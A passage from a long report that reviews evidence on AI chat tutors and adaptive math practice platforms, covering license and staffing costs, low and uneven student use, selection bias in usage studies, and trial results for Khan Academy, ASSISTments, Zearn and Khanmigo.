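The license, however, is a small part of the cost of using a tutor well. If a staff member who costs $40 an hour supervises 20 students for 18 hours a year, supervision costs $36 per student, more than twice the price of the license. A poor district could buy the software easily and still struggle to staff the sessions.

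Second, the technology is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, performance that now costs 100 times as much as a cheap model would fall to that model's current price in under two years. A free tutor in 2028 could then match the paid tutor of 2026, at least on the skills that benchmarks measure.

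By then the paid tutor will probably have improved too, so falling prices will make the free version better, but it may not catch up. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how much better a tutor of school math can get. In Xu's test, GPT-5 scored a perfect 5.00 for correctness and the cheap model scored 4.68, so a newer model has little room to be more accurate on such questions. The scores left more room for improvement in scaffolding. Some of what schools pay for has little to do with the model. However cheap each reply becomes, a company can still set a monthly limit on free help or charge for reports to teachers.

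Price is most likely to divide students where schools don't buy an AI tutor and leave the choice to families. Some families will pay for unlimited help from the newest model, and others will rely on a free general-purpose chatbot.

### Languages

A student who is still learning English may have an account but be unable to follow the explanations. Developers of adaptive practice platforms have to translate every problem, hint and video ahead of time, which is expensive for languages with few speakers. A language model can reply in many languages without that work, so chat tutors could reach more of these students.

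So far the evidence on English learners consists mostly of product descriptions. Goblins advertises that students can work in whatever language they think in, and adds that Khan Academy released a multilingual test version of Khanmigo over 2025–26. Neither claim comes with test results for English learners. A school with many of these students would need to know whether the tutor can interpret their speech and handwriting as well as typed text, and whether it also teaches the English terms. A student who learns to add fractions entirely in Spanish still has to recognize "denominator" on a test in English.

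## Use: why the students who need help most use tutors least

Most students who have an AI tutor hardly use it, and students who are behind often use it least. Differences in use can matter more than differences in access. In the earlier example, the difference between 12 and 4 hours of practice widened the gap several times as much as the difference in home computers did. Use differs most clearly by prior achievement. Differences by income and race are less consistent, and sometimes the poorer group uses tutors more.

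### The 5 percent problem

MAP Accelerator is a version of Khan Academy's practice platform that chooses each student's lessons based on their scores on MAP Growth, a test that many US schools give several times a year. *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, a 2022 paper by three Khan Academy researchers, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, covered 181,359 students in grades 3 to 8 in 99 districts. Students who practiced for at least 30 minutes a week, as Khan Academy recommends, gained 0.26 SD more than similar students who practiced for less than 15 minutes.

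Only 4.7 percent of the students practiced that much. Laurence Holt, a senior adviser at the education organization XQ Institute, wrote about this in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). Holt compares it to a drug that 95 of 100 patients don't take as prescribed. In the Khan Academy data, 41 percent of students never used the platform. Another 45 percent used it for less than 15 minutes a week, and half of those practiced for under two hours all year.

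Suppose the heavy users gained 0.26 SD, the 9 percent of students who practiced for 15 to 29 minutes a week gained an estimated 0.15 SD, and nobody else gained anything. The average gain across all students would then be about 0.026 SD, a tenth of the published figure.

Holt cites gains of 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL, all for students who used the program as recommended. The DreamBox figure comes from a 2016 study by Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research, which covered schools in Howard County, Maryland, and in Rocketship, a charter school network. The study's technical appendix also estimates the average student's gain. In Howard County in 2014–15, students in classrooms that used DreamBox averaged about 7 hours on its lessons and scored about 1.9 percentile points higher than similar students elsewhere. That is roughly 0.05 SD, a quarter of Holt's DreamBox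 figure.

Holt writes that similarly few students follow the recommendations for the other products, but that seems wrong for i-Ready. Its maker, Curriculum Associates, told Korbey for *The Practice Problem* (2025) that about 60 percent of students in the early grades and 40 percent in middle school met its recommended practice time. The company's standard may be easier to meet, since its study counted students who practiced for 30 to 49 minutes a week in half the weeks of the school year. Khan Academy's figure was also low outside the pandemic year. In 2021–22, 5.5 percent of students reached 30 minutes a week and 41 percent again did not use the platform, according to Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023).

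### Who the heavy users are

Holt argues that these programs may give the most help to the students who need it least. The main evidence is a 2022 study of Zearn, another math platform, in Washington, DC. The students who used Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income parts of the city.

Holt acknowledges that the Khan Academy study shows no such pattern, and some figures in its appendix show the reverse. About 5 percent of students in the poorest schools, where at least three-quarters qualify for subsidized meals, reached 30 minutes of practice a week, compared with about 2 percent in the schools with the fewest such students. Roughly 6 percent of Hispanic students reached the threshold, versus 4 percent of white students and 3 percent of Black students. The researchers knew each student's race but only the school's poverty rate, so the data can't show whether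 low-income students practiced more or less than their classmates.

Auletto (2024), in *How Students Use Digital Learning Materials*, analyzed a year of i-Ready lessons in math and reading by 4.3 million students in grades 1 to 5. Students who started the year below grade level spent as long on each lesson as students who started on grade level, but they completed fewer lessons and so spent less time on the platform. They also passed a slightly smaller share of the lessons they tried.

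### Why heavy users' gains overstate the effect

Comparisons of heavy and light users are prone to selection bias, because the students who practice most would probably have learned more math than their classmates even without the platform.

Grimaldi and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. Students who practiced more math on the platform also improved more in reading, which a math program has little reason to affect. To remove whatever advantage was raising both scores, the researchers subtracted the reading difference from the math difference:

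**estimated effect = (heavy users' math growth − light users' math growth) − (heavy users' reading growth − light users' reading growth)**

The subtraction left 0.26 SD. It removes the influence of parents who support schoolwork in general, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't remove the influence of a keen interest in math or an unusually good math teacher.

The 0.26 SD is also only roughly 0.13 SD on the usual scale, which uses SDs of scores. It measures growth from fall to spring, in SDs of the growth that students with the same starting score usually make, and growth varies less than scores do. In the Howard County data, which come from the same test, the SD of growth was about half the SD of scores.

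Khan Academy later tried a stronger method, comparing 102,446 students with themselves a year earlier. Each additional hour of practice went with 0.018 SD more growth, or roughly 0.009 SD on the usual scale. Comparing students with themselves removes the influence of constant traits, such as diligence, but not of changes in their lives. For example, a student whose parents begin to take an interest in math may both practice more and learn more. Students increased their practice by only 1.1 hours on average, so the estimate is a weak guide to what 18 more hours would do.

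Zearn's estimated effect was much smaller in a randomized trial than in the company's own comparison. The company matched students who met its usage goals with similar students who did not, and found differences of 0.27 to 0.40 SD. Pane, Doss and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, then randomly assigned 64 Texas schools to use Zearn or carry on as usual. The estimated gain was about 0.08 to 0.10 SD, enough to move a median student to the 53rd or 54th percentile, and was not statistically significant. The estimates differ partly because the trial measured the effect on everyone in the Zearn schools, including light users, and the other schools had practice software of their own. Selection also contributes because, as Pane and colleagues point out, the matched students still differed in whether they met the goals, and whatever caused that difference may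 also affect scores.

### Two trials with time set aside

Students might just need time in the day to use a tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which elementary schools and after-school programs were supposed to set aside that time. The AI tutor taught reading, not math, and more than 80 percent of the students were economically disadvantaged.

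Every student was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some spent the full half hour using the tutor alone. The others worked in groups of two to five with a human helper, who did not teach reading. The helper checked in with the students for about 10 minutes, supervised them on the tutor for 15 minutes, and ended with a short reflection. In one district the helpers were after-school staff, and in the other they were middle school students with good grades in English.

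| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | After school, grades 1–5 | School day, grades 1–3 |
| Students with a helper / alone | 84 / 90 | 36 / 145 |
| Working alone: ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Working alone: minutes a week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Effect of a helper: minutes a week | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Effect of a helper: stories read a week | +0.20 | +0.92 |
| Effect of a helper: reading score | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

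Students who worked alone used the tutor for less than a tenth of the planned hour a week. Those who ever opened it were higher achieving and less likely to receive special education services than those who never did. Robinson and colleagues note that staff may have excused some students, though everyone was supposed to take part.

Helpers raised use even though their sessions left half as much time for the tutor. But the increase in District A was only one minute a week, which could be due to chance, and helpers did not significantly change the share of students who ever logged on. Over the whole program, students practiced about 22 minutes more on average in District A and 98 minutes more in District B. Reading scores did not change significantly in either district, and so little extra practice was very unlikely to produce a significant change.

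These trials show that students may make little use of a scheduled tutor and that a human can raise use somewhat. They can't show whether the tutor teaches reading, since no group went without it. The trials were small, and the students were younger than most in studies of math software. Still, about 40 to 47 percent of students never logged on, close to the 41 percent in Khan Academy's much larger math data.

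### Tutoring that students must ask for

Students usually have to ask an AI chat tutor for help before it responds, as they do with some human tutoring services. In spring 2021 Aspire, a California charter school network, gave about 7,000 middle and high school students free, unlimited help in any core subject from human tutors, by typed chat. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2022) found in *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* that only 19 percent of students ever used it without extra encouragement. Their *Supplementary Materials for The inequity of opt-in educational resources* show that 22.7 percent of students who had passed all their fall courses logged on at least once, compared with 11.6 percent of those who had not.

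Log-on rates did not differ significantly by income, race or home language. Students who qualified for subsidized meals logged on at almost the same rate as those who didn't (18.8 and 18.3 percent). About three-quarters of the students were low-income and about three-quarters were Hispanic, so the comparison groups were small. Girls were much more likely than boys to log on (23 and 15 percent).

The students who stayed away may have had the most to gain. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), a study of another on-demand service with human tutors, reports larger effects for students with lower prior mastery, but slightly smaller ones for students of low socioeconomic status.

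Robinson, Bisht and Loeb also randomly assigned 4,763 of the Aspire students to four groups. Students in one group received mail and emails encouraging them to ask for help, and parents in another received mail and text messages. In the third group both students and parents received messages, and in the fourth neither did. Messages to students alone had no effect, but messages to both students and parents raised use by 46 percent. Among students who had not passed all their fall courses, messages to both raised the share who logged on by 14 percentage points, which closed the gap with their higher-achieving classmates.

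Only about a quarter of students ever logged on to the on-demand tutoring service. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* concludes that the service probably did not reduce inequality and may have increased it. Even if all students had used it equally, struggling students would have received no more help than everyone else.

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* (2026) similarly reports that only around 15 percent of students with access to its chat tutor, Khanmigo, engage with it, but does not define "engage". McGraw Prize, relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes these students as the ones who chose to click on Khanmigo's icon. If so, the share who use it regularly is lower, because a student who clicked once would count.

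In Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, founder Sal Khan compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom, waits for students to come over, and so hears from only a few of them. He said Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students.

Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo for its partner districts. It now appears inside the practice problems, offers help without waiting for a question and asks students to explain their answers. Khan, the founder, writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the old version required students to recognize that they needed help and know how to ask for it. Khan Academy wrote in spring 2026 that some of the changes were already working well, but it gave no figures on how much students who are behind use Khanmigo.

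### Why a stuck student might not ask

Some students know they are stuck and still avoid help. Stacy Marple, a researcher at the education nonprofit WestEd, told Holt about a class in which few students watched the videos that explained difficult concepts. The program counted each video as a hint and deducted points, and a student who lost enough points might have to start the problem set again, so struggling students had the most reason to avoid the videos. Students also avoid help when there is no penalty. Oreopoulos and Low found that in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, the median student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, although 96 percent of students had tried it at least once.

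Other students may put off logging on because it takes up free time tonight and the reward, a better grade, is months away. The work can also take longer for a student who is behind. A Minnesota parent told Korbey that IXL assignments, which ended when a student reached a set score, took one of her children 20 minutes and could take the other, who has dyslexia, up to three hours.

The Aspire experiment offers some support for this explanation. Students already knew about the service, so if they had only needed a reminder, messaging them should have worked. Messages worked only when they also went to a parent, who may care more about the grade. But the parents got texts, while the students got emails they may never have opened.

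Some students don't know what to ask. Marple watched a seventh grader click through every answer to a question that began, "Using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations, isolate the variable." The student said she didn't really know what the question meant, and the program offered no way to look up words like *isolate*. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat that students aren't good at asking questions. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, tried Khanmigo with her classes and found that it did little for students who didn't know what they were looking for. The evidence is mostly observations like these. A trial that gave some students the old Khanmigo and others the redesigned one would test the explanation directly.

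Language barriers appear to reduce learning more than use. In the Khan Academy study, districts where at least a fifth of students were English learners had 7 percent of all students but 24 percent of those who reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. About one in six of their students met the recommendation, more than three times the overall rate. But these students advanced by 5.3 skills per hour of practice, compared with 8.9 in districts with few English learners, and the heavy users' gains were smaller. Students could switch the platform to another language, yet 99.7 percent of use in these districts was in English. Grimaldi and colleagues suggest that students may not have known about the option or may have been told not to use it. These figures cover all students in the districts, many of whom were not English learners.

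Missed school probably explains less. Auletto found that students did 83 percent of i-Ready lessons during school hours, so students who are often absent lose practice time. But a student who misses one day in ten would lose only about a tenth of those lessons, if practice is spread evenly over the year. Absence could matter more if the class moves on and returning students can no longer follow the problems.

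### Schedules or students

Companies that make tutoring software often blame low use on poor implementation. The chief executive of Amira, an AI reading tutor, told the education news site The 74 that research has repeatedly found benefits from tutors like theirs, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026). The company argues that AI tutoring works when schools implement it well. On this view, students practice when a teacher tells them to, so a district that wants more practice should look at its timetable.

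More than half of the variation in students' use of DreamBox and MAP Accelerator was between districts, schools or teachers rather than between students of the same teacher. Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research found that in Howard County in 2013–14, 34 percent of the variation in DreamBox use was between schools and 23 percent was between teachers in the same school. In Rocketship schools, the two together accounted for 63 to 74 percent. Grimaldi and colleagues found that differences between districts, schools and teachers accounted for 57 percent of the variation in MAP Accelerator use.

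In the reading trials too, low use seems to come more from sessions rarely taking place than from students disliking the tutor, since students who disliked it might be expected to log on and quit early. Students working alone used the tutor in only about four weeks of programs that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks, and in those weeks they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B. Use also differed greatly between the two schools in District B. Students working alone averaged 18 minutes a week in one and 3 in the other, although the first figure comes from only 13 students.

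Teachers can reverse the usual pattern. In Howard County, students with lower scores the year before spent more time on DreamBox, apparently because teachers used it to help them catch up. The correlation was weak (−0.13 in one year and −0.18 in the next) but statistically significant in both years. Much of Howard County's practice outside school hours took place in programs for selected students. At Rocketship, where practice outside school was mostly voluntary, students did about half as much of it, and prior scores had little relation to total use.

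But the timetable doesn't fully explain the differences in use. In the MAP Accelerator data, 43 percent of the variation in use was among students with the same teacher. The Aspire service had no timetable, and struggling students logged on half as often as their classmates. The shares of variation also don't show whether students who are behind tend to be in classes that practice less or to practice less than their own classmates.

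Schools may also have a good reason to give these students less time on the software. Kristen Huff of Curriculum Associates told Korbey that teachers often pull the students who are furthest behind out of class for small-group or individual help, and that those students are often not ready to practice alone. Auletto's lower figures for students below grade level may partly reflect this. A student who misses half an hour of i-Ready to work on fractions with a teacher will have less recorded usage but may have learned more.

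## Who gains most from adaptive practice platforms

Students who are behind may learn less from a practice platform than their classmates, even when they use it. In the largest study of this question, higher-achieving students gained most from Khan Academy in ordinary classrooms, partly because they practiced more and got through more skills. Results are less consistent for ASSISTments, a free online homework platform. Weaker students gained more than stronger ones in a randomized trial in Maine, but a later trial in North Carolina suggested the opposite. Most of this research groups students by prior achievement, not by income or race.

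### What an hour on Khan Academy is worth

In *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, Eames, Brunskill, Yamkovenko and colleagues (2026) followed more than 200,000 students over three years in districts that licensed Khan Academy's MAP Accelerator. Classrooms that averaged 6.6 hours of practice a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored 0.031 SD higher in math than they would have with no practice. The researchers project a gain of 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week. The first gain would move a median student to about the 51st percentile, and the second to about the 53rd. The larger gain is about a quarter of the average effect of human tutoring in trials.

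The gain at 6.6 hours is 0.0047 SD per hour, the rate used in the earlier examples. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice. This surprised Emma Brunskill, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the study, because she had expected students to need a minimum amount of practice before they benefited at all, according to Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*. A minimum would have hurt students who are behind, because they are the most likely to fall short of it. The linear pattern also makes the 5 percent problem that Holt described in Education Next less severe, since light users seem to learn a little rather than nothing.

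Higher-achieving students gained most. Eames and colleagues say this is partly because these students spent more time on the platform and progressed through more skills than lower-achieving students.

### Comparing classrooms instead of students

The researchers measured each student's practice by the average hours of the student's classmates, not the student's own hours. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that this guards against bias from changes in a student's life, such as a new private tutor, that could raise both practice and scores. Such a change would hardly affect the classmates' hours.

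Eames and colleagues also compared students with themselves in other years, as Khan Academy had done. They did the same for teachers, which controls for lasting differences in teaching skill. Suppose a teacher's classes average 4 hours of practice one year and 10 the next, and students score 0.028 SD better than usual in the second year. The researchers would attribute that improvement to the six extra hours.

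However, a class's average practice time might rise by an hour because strong students practice 90 minutes more and weak students 30 minutes more. The strong students would then gain more even if everyone learned at the same rate. The finding that higher achievers gain most therefore combines differences in practice time with differences in gain per hour, and the headline figures do not separate the two.

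The method could still give wrong results if teachers increased practice in the same years that something else raised math scores. Yamkovenko reports three checks for this. Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy drove the changes more than individual teachers did. Changes in math practice were unrelated to reading scores, so better teaching in general is unlikely to explain the math gains. Replacing the classroom average with the school average gave essentially the same results.

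These checks can't rule out a school-wide push in math as the cause of the gains. If a principal buys a new math textbook, hires a math coach and asks everyone to use Khan Academy more, math scores may rise while reading scores stay flat, and every teacher's use will rise together. That school would pass all three checks even if the coach caused most of the improvement. The data also cover only about 0 to 30 hours of practice a year, so they don't show what would happen if software replaced ordinary lessons.

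Two of the five authors, Yamkovenko and Kodi Weatherholtz, work at Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board. The study's *Replication Package* (2025) makes the code public but not the student data, which belong to Khan Academy and the company behind the MAP Growth test. Outsiders who want to repeat the analysis must ask Yamkovenko for access to the data. However, the new estimate is less favorable to Khan Academy than its own earlier ones. Its previous comparison of students with themselves estimated the effect of an hour of practice at roughly 0.009 SD on the usual scale, about twice the new figure.

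### Time spent and skills mastered

Brunskill told Stanford that when the researchers counted skills mastered on the platform instead of time spent, high and low achievers benefited more equally. To see why this matters, split the gain per hour into two parts:

**gain per hour = skills mastered per hour × gain per skill**

If students gain about the same from each skill they master but different amounts from each hour of practice, the difference must come from how many skills they master in an hour. A struggling student would then gain about as much as anyone else from mastering a skill, but would take longer to master it.

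Grimaldi's *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, a Khan Academy summary, reports that the same study found gains of 0.09 to 0.18 SD for students who practiced 30 more minutes a week or mastered 60 more skills a year. The lower figure matches the estimate for 30 minutes a week, so the upper one is presumably for the 60 skills. Each additional skill would then correspond to a gain of roughly 0.003 SD.

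Suppose that a stronger student masters two skills an hour and a weaker student one. After 18 hours each, the stronger student has mastered 36 skills and gained 0.108 SD, while the weaker student has mastered 18 and gained 0.054 SD. The gap has grown by 0.054 SD, even though each skill helped both students equally. To keep up, the weaker student would need 36 hours of practice or enough help to master two skills an hour.

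Students who learn the same amount from each problem can still master skills at different speeds. Suppose mastery means having an 80 percent chance of solving a problem, and each practice problem raises that chance by 2.5 percentage points. A student who starts at 70 percent needs 4 problems, and one who starts at 50 percent needs 12. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, an analysis of more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courses at two-year colleges, found that students' prior math preparation strongly affected what they knew at the start, but that they learned at nearly the same rate. The same pattern could explain Khan Academy's results, but the study isn't evidence that it does, because college chemistry students differ greatly from struggling sixth graders.

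Counting the skills students master online, unlike counting their hours, can credit the software with math they learned elsewhere. A student who already knows how to add fractions can earn credit for the skill in a few minutes without learning anything, and a student who learns a lot of math in class will master more skills online because of it. The link between skills mastered and test scores therefore probably overstates what the software contributes.

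Brunskill nevertheless recommends that teachers watch students' progress instead of their time. Eames and colleagues suggest that encouraging focused work on mastering skills, especially among struggling students, might narrow achievement gaps, but they did not test this. If a teacher asked everyone in the example to master 36 skills, the weaker student would need twice as many hours as the stronger one. If those hours had to come from home, stronger students could easily be the only ones to meet the target. A skill target can also tempt students to choose the easiest lessons.

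### Income, race and English learners

In a 2022 Khan Academy study, Grimaldi and colleagues looked for differences between demographic groups. Heavy users made larger gains than light users in every group they examined, and they found no meaningful differences in the benefit by race, gender, grade or school poverty.

That result is weaker evidence of equal benefit than it sounds. Over half of the students attended schools where at least three-quarters of students qualified for subsidized meals, so poor schools had about 4,800 heavy users, while the richest schools had only about 260. A comparison with so few students on one side could miss a considerable difference. The researchers also left out American Indian and Alaska Native students because there were too few to analyze.

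Districts with many English learners were the exception. Heavy users there gained less, and students progressed more slowly. At the measured rates, a student there would need about 30 hours to make the progress that a student in a district with few English learners makes in 18. Students in districts with a moderate share progressed at a pace in between. Grimaldi and colleagues suggest that learning new material in a second language overloads students, and cite research in which programs that teach in a student's first language did better. Lower starting scores could also explain the slower pace.

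Khan Academy (2025) analyzed 13 schools in Newark, New Jersey, a high-poverty district, with more than 6,000 students in grades 3 to 8, most of them Hispanic or Black. Trends were consistent by race, gender and eligibility for subsidized lunch, but over 90 percent of the students were in the lunch program, leaving at most about 600 who were not. A separate three-year analysis of Newark data, which Grimaldi summarizes, linked 18 more hours of practice or 60 more skills to nearly double the average yearly gain on the state test. Both analyses support the view that the platform can help students in a high-poverty district, but they provide little evidence on whether it would help better-off students more.

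A platform that favors high achievers will probably favor better-off students too, but by much less. In the earlier example, stronger students gain 0.108 SD and weaker students 0.054 SD. If 60 percent of low-income students and 40 percent of better-off students are in the weaker group, low-income students gain 0.076 SD on average and better-off students 0.086 SD. The achievement gap between stronger and weaker students then widens by 0.054 SD, and the gap between low-income and better-off students by about 0.011 SD.

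### ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

In ASSISTments, the teacher chooses the problems. Students do their homework online, and the program marks each answer immediately and offers hints on some problems. Teachers can also assign "skill builders," sets of similar problems that use mastery learning and are the only part of the program that adjusts the amount of practice to the student. Afterward the teacher gets a grid of students and problems, showing which problems many students missed and which wrong answers were common.

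Several small experiments have suggested that immediate feedback matters. In one, 28 students did four days of homework either on paper or in ASSISTments, and those who used the software scored 0.6 SD higher. In another, 63 students all worked on computers, and those who got immediate feedback scored higher than those who got feedback from a teacher the next day.

Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, then ran a much larger trial with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 Maine schools. They randomly assigned some schools to use ASSISTments, with training for teachers, and the rest to continue with their usual homework. Students in both groups had laptops, because Maine gives every seventh grader one to take home. Before the trial, undergraduates entered every homework problem from the ASSISTments schools' textbooks into the platform,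 so teachers could keep assigning their usual problems.

*How big is that?* (Roschelle, Murphy and colleagues, 2017) reports that students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test at the end of the year, and that students with low prior achievement benefited most. The trial took place in Maine and most of the students were white, so it is a poor guide to racial gaps. Neil Heffernan, who helped create ASSISTments, was a co-principal investigator on the grant, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the federal agency that funded the research. Blueprints, a registry of programs for young people, nonetheless describes the evaluators as independent.

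IES also paid for a second trial, in North Carolina, to see whether the results would hold elsewhere. *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) reports that it began with 63 schools and 9,073 seventh graders. The state canceled its tests in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so the researchers used the state test at the end of eighth grade, a year after the students had stopped using the program. WestEd (2024), whose researchers ran the trial, reports that students from the ASSISTments schools were still ahead. Few education programs have shown a measurable effect that long after they ended. In its review of *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning*, the federal What Works Clearinghouse (2025) gave the trial its highest rating for research design.

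This time, however, students who scored above the median in sixth grade seemed to gain more than those below it, though the difference just missed statistical significance. About half of the 5,991 students in the analysis had not been proficient in sixth grade, so the comparison is roughly between proficient and non-proficient students.

Chance could account for the disagreement, since even large trials measure differences between groups imprecisely. The timing of the tests might also explain it. Students in Maine took the test in the year they used the program, while those in North Carolina had another year of math first. Students who were already proficient may have been better able to use that year to build on what they had learned. But *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026) tracked students through a semester on an AI math platform and found that higher achievers improved early, while median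 and lower achievers caught on later. A test halfway through that semester would have made the platform look worse for struggling students than a test at the end. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it disrupted the year in which the North Carolina students used ASSISTments.

### What separates the platforms that narrowed gaps

| Platform and setting | Comparison | Average gain | Who gained more, by prior achievement |
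|---|---|---|---|
| MAP Accelerator, US districts | Changes in classroom practice time | 0.031 SD at 6.6 hours a year | Higher achievers |
| ASSISTments, Maine | Schools assigned at random | 0.18 SD | Lower achievers |
| ASSISTments, North Carolina | Schools assigned at random | Positive a year later | Higher achievers, not quite significant |

MAP Accelerator, which uses each student's test scores to pick lessons at the right level, helped higher achievers most, while lower achievers gained most in a trial of ASSISTments, which mostly gives a whole class the same homework. This is surprising, because one might expect the more adaptive software to do more for students who are behind.

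How much a platform relies on students doing extra work may matter more. MAP Accelerator adds practice to ordinary math lessons, and stronger students do more of it. ASSISTments improves homework that teachers were already assigning to everyone, so it depends less on extra work. Weaker students also make more mistakes, and on paper they can repeat the same mistake through ten problems before a teacher sees it. Immediate correction should help them more than classmates who get nine out of ten right.

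The training in Maine encouraged teachers to have students rework problems they had gotten wrong, and to spend class time on the problems many students had missed and the misunderstandings behind common wrong answers. Students who had understood the homework would get less from that discussion.

The evidence for these explanations is thin. The North Carolina schools used the same software, but stronger students seem to have gained more there. If homework with immediate feedback narrowed the gap in Maine, it should have done the same in North Carolina, unless the pandemic or the later test interfered. Together, the two trials make it reasonable to expect that ASSISTments will raise average scores, but not that it will narrow the gap. Khan Academy does not always favor stronger students either. In the Indian trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, where staff supervised the practice, students gained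 across achievement levels.

These results and a recent study of hybrid tutoring suggest that the brand of software matters less than how schools use it. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) compared students who had only the software with students who also had remote human tutors. The tutors approached lower-performing students without waiting for them to ask. Adding tutors improved performance on the MAP test by an average of 61 percent, apparently measured as growth. The students whom tutors approached improved by a further 75 percent, and the gap between lower and higher performers narrowed.

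## Trials of chat tutors with struggling students

Chat tutors have so far raised struggling students' math scores by small amounts, about as much as practice software does without a chatbot. The longest trial gave Khanmigo to middle school students who were behind in math, and most of them rarely used it when they got something wrong. A shorter trial tested a tutor that offered help automatically after a mistake, and students who used it scored only slightly higher a week later, if at all. Neither trial found a significant difference by income or race, but both could easily have missed a moderate one.

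### Khanmigo in remedial classes

Hamilton County Schools, the Tennessee district that includes Chattanooga, gives middle school students who are behind in math an extra 25-to-40-minute session each day, in groups of about four to eight. The district chooses them mainly by their MAP Growth test scores. Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades in each of 18 middle schools to spend the sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. That gave 28 grade groups with Khanmigo and 25 without.

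About 2,500 students took part. Roughly two-thirds qualified for free or reduced-price meals, almost half were Black, a fifth were Hispanic and about a quarter were in special education. They typically began a term about 0.67 standard deviations below the average for their grade. Khan Academy used each student's latest MAP scores to choose exercises at the right level. Students could open Khanmigo with one click, and Khan Academy had set it to give hints and ask questions without supplying answers.

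In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison groups' teachers also used practice software such as Waggle, IXL, Zearn or DeltaMath, either for the whole session or alongside worksheets and small-group teaching. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the Khanmigo students got no extra math time. The trial therefore tests whether Khan Academy with Khanmigo works better than the remedial teaching that schools already provide, which is a harder test than a comparison with no remedial teaching.

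| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice per student | 5.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Average gain for all assigned students | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| Implied gain from a full year in the sessions | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a median student to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The margin of error for the two-year figure runs from just below zero to about 0.13 SD. Oreopoulos and Low also measured gains term by term, which gave them more data, and found a gain of 0.04 SD a term, which was barely statistically significant. Students gained more in the year they practiced more, but the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

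Students leave the remedial sessions once their scores rise, so the implied gain from a full year of sessions is larger than the average gain. Oreopoulos and Low kept the students who left in the analysis, since dropping them would have made the program look worse than it was. In 2025–26, students assigned to Khanmigo spent about 61 percent of their terms in the sessions. Dividing the average gain by that share gives 0.14 SD for a student who stayed all year. This assumes the benefit ended when students left, so 0.14 is too high if some of it lasted.

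Only students who were behind got the program, so even the smaller gain would narrow the gap between them and their grade's average. That gain, 0.084 SD, would close about an eighth of the gap in a year if it lasted and classmates outside the sessions got nothing comparable.

It is unclear whether the gain lasts. Assignment to Khanmigo in the first year had no detectable effect on the next fall's scores, but the first-year gain was so small that the trial could hardly have detected a lasting one. In the second year, students new to the program gained 0.22 SD and those in their second year of it gained 0.09 SD, although these figures come from a smaller and unusual group who stayed behind for two years. The paper, dated August 2026, also lacks results from the Tennessee state test, which will matter because MAP scores determine the exercises students get on Khan Academy, so they may have practiced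 material unusually close to what the MAP test covers.

### How much of the gain came from the chatbot

Khanmigo itself probably contributed little. Each hour of practice in the Tennessee trial raised scores by 0.0072 SD, compared with the 0.0047 SD that Eames and colleagues estimated for Khan Academy without a chatbot. But the margin of error on the Tennessee estimate runs from about zero to 0.015 SD. Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills gained more. After Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more did not gain more.

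Records of what students typed are consistent with this. They cover 563 students in 2025–26 and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Students made a mistake in more than half of the sessions, and they messaged Khanmigo in only a sixth of the sessions with a mistake. Although 96 percent of students messaged it at least once, the median student did so in 17 percent of the sessions with a mistake. A quarter of students messaged it in about 8 percent or fewer of those sessions, and another quarter in 31 percent or more.

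| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk," a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the problem | 9.3% |

About one message in seven contained a student's own question or reasoning. The short answers are harder to judge, because a student who types only "48" may be making little effort or may just be answering the question, since Khanmigo works by asking for the next step.

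Khan Academy made the tutor's chat window open automatically in January 2026, partway through the trial. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged the tutor, so opening the window for them does not seem to be enough to get them to message more. Khan Academy's larger redesign of the tutor reached partner districts after the trial's sessions had ended.

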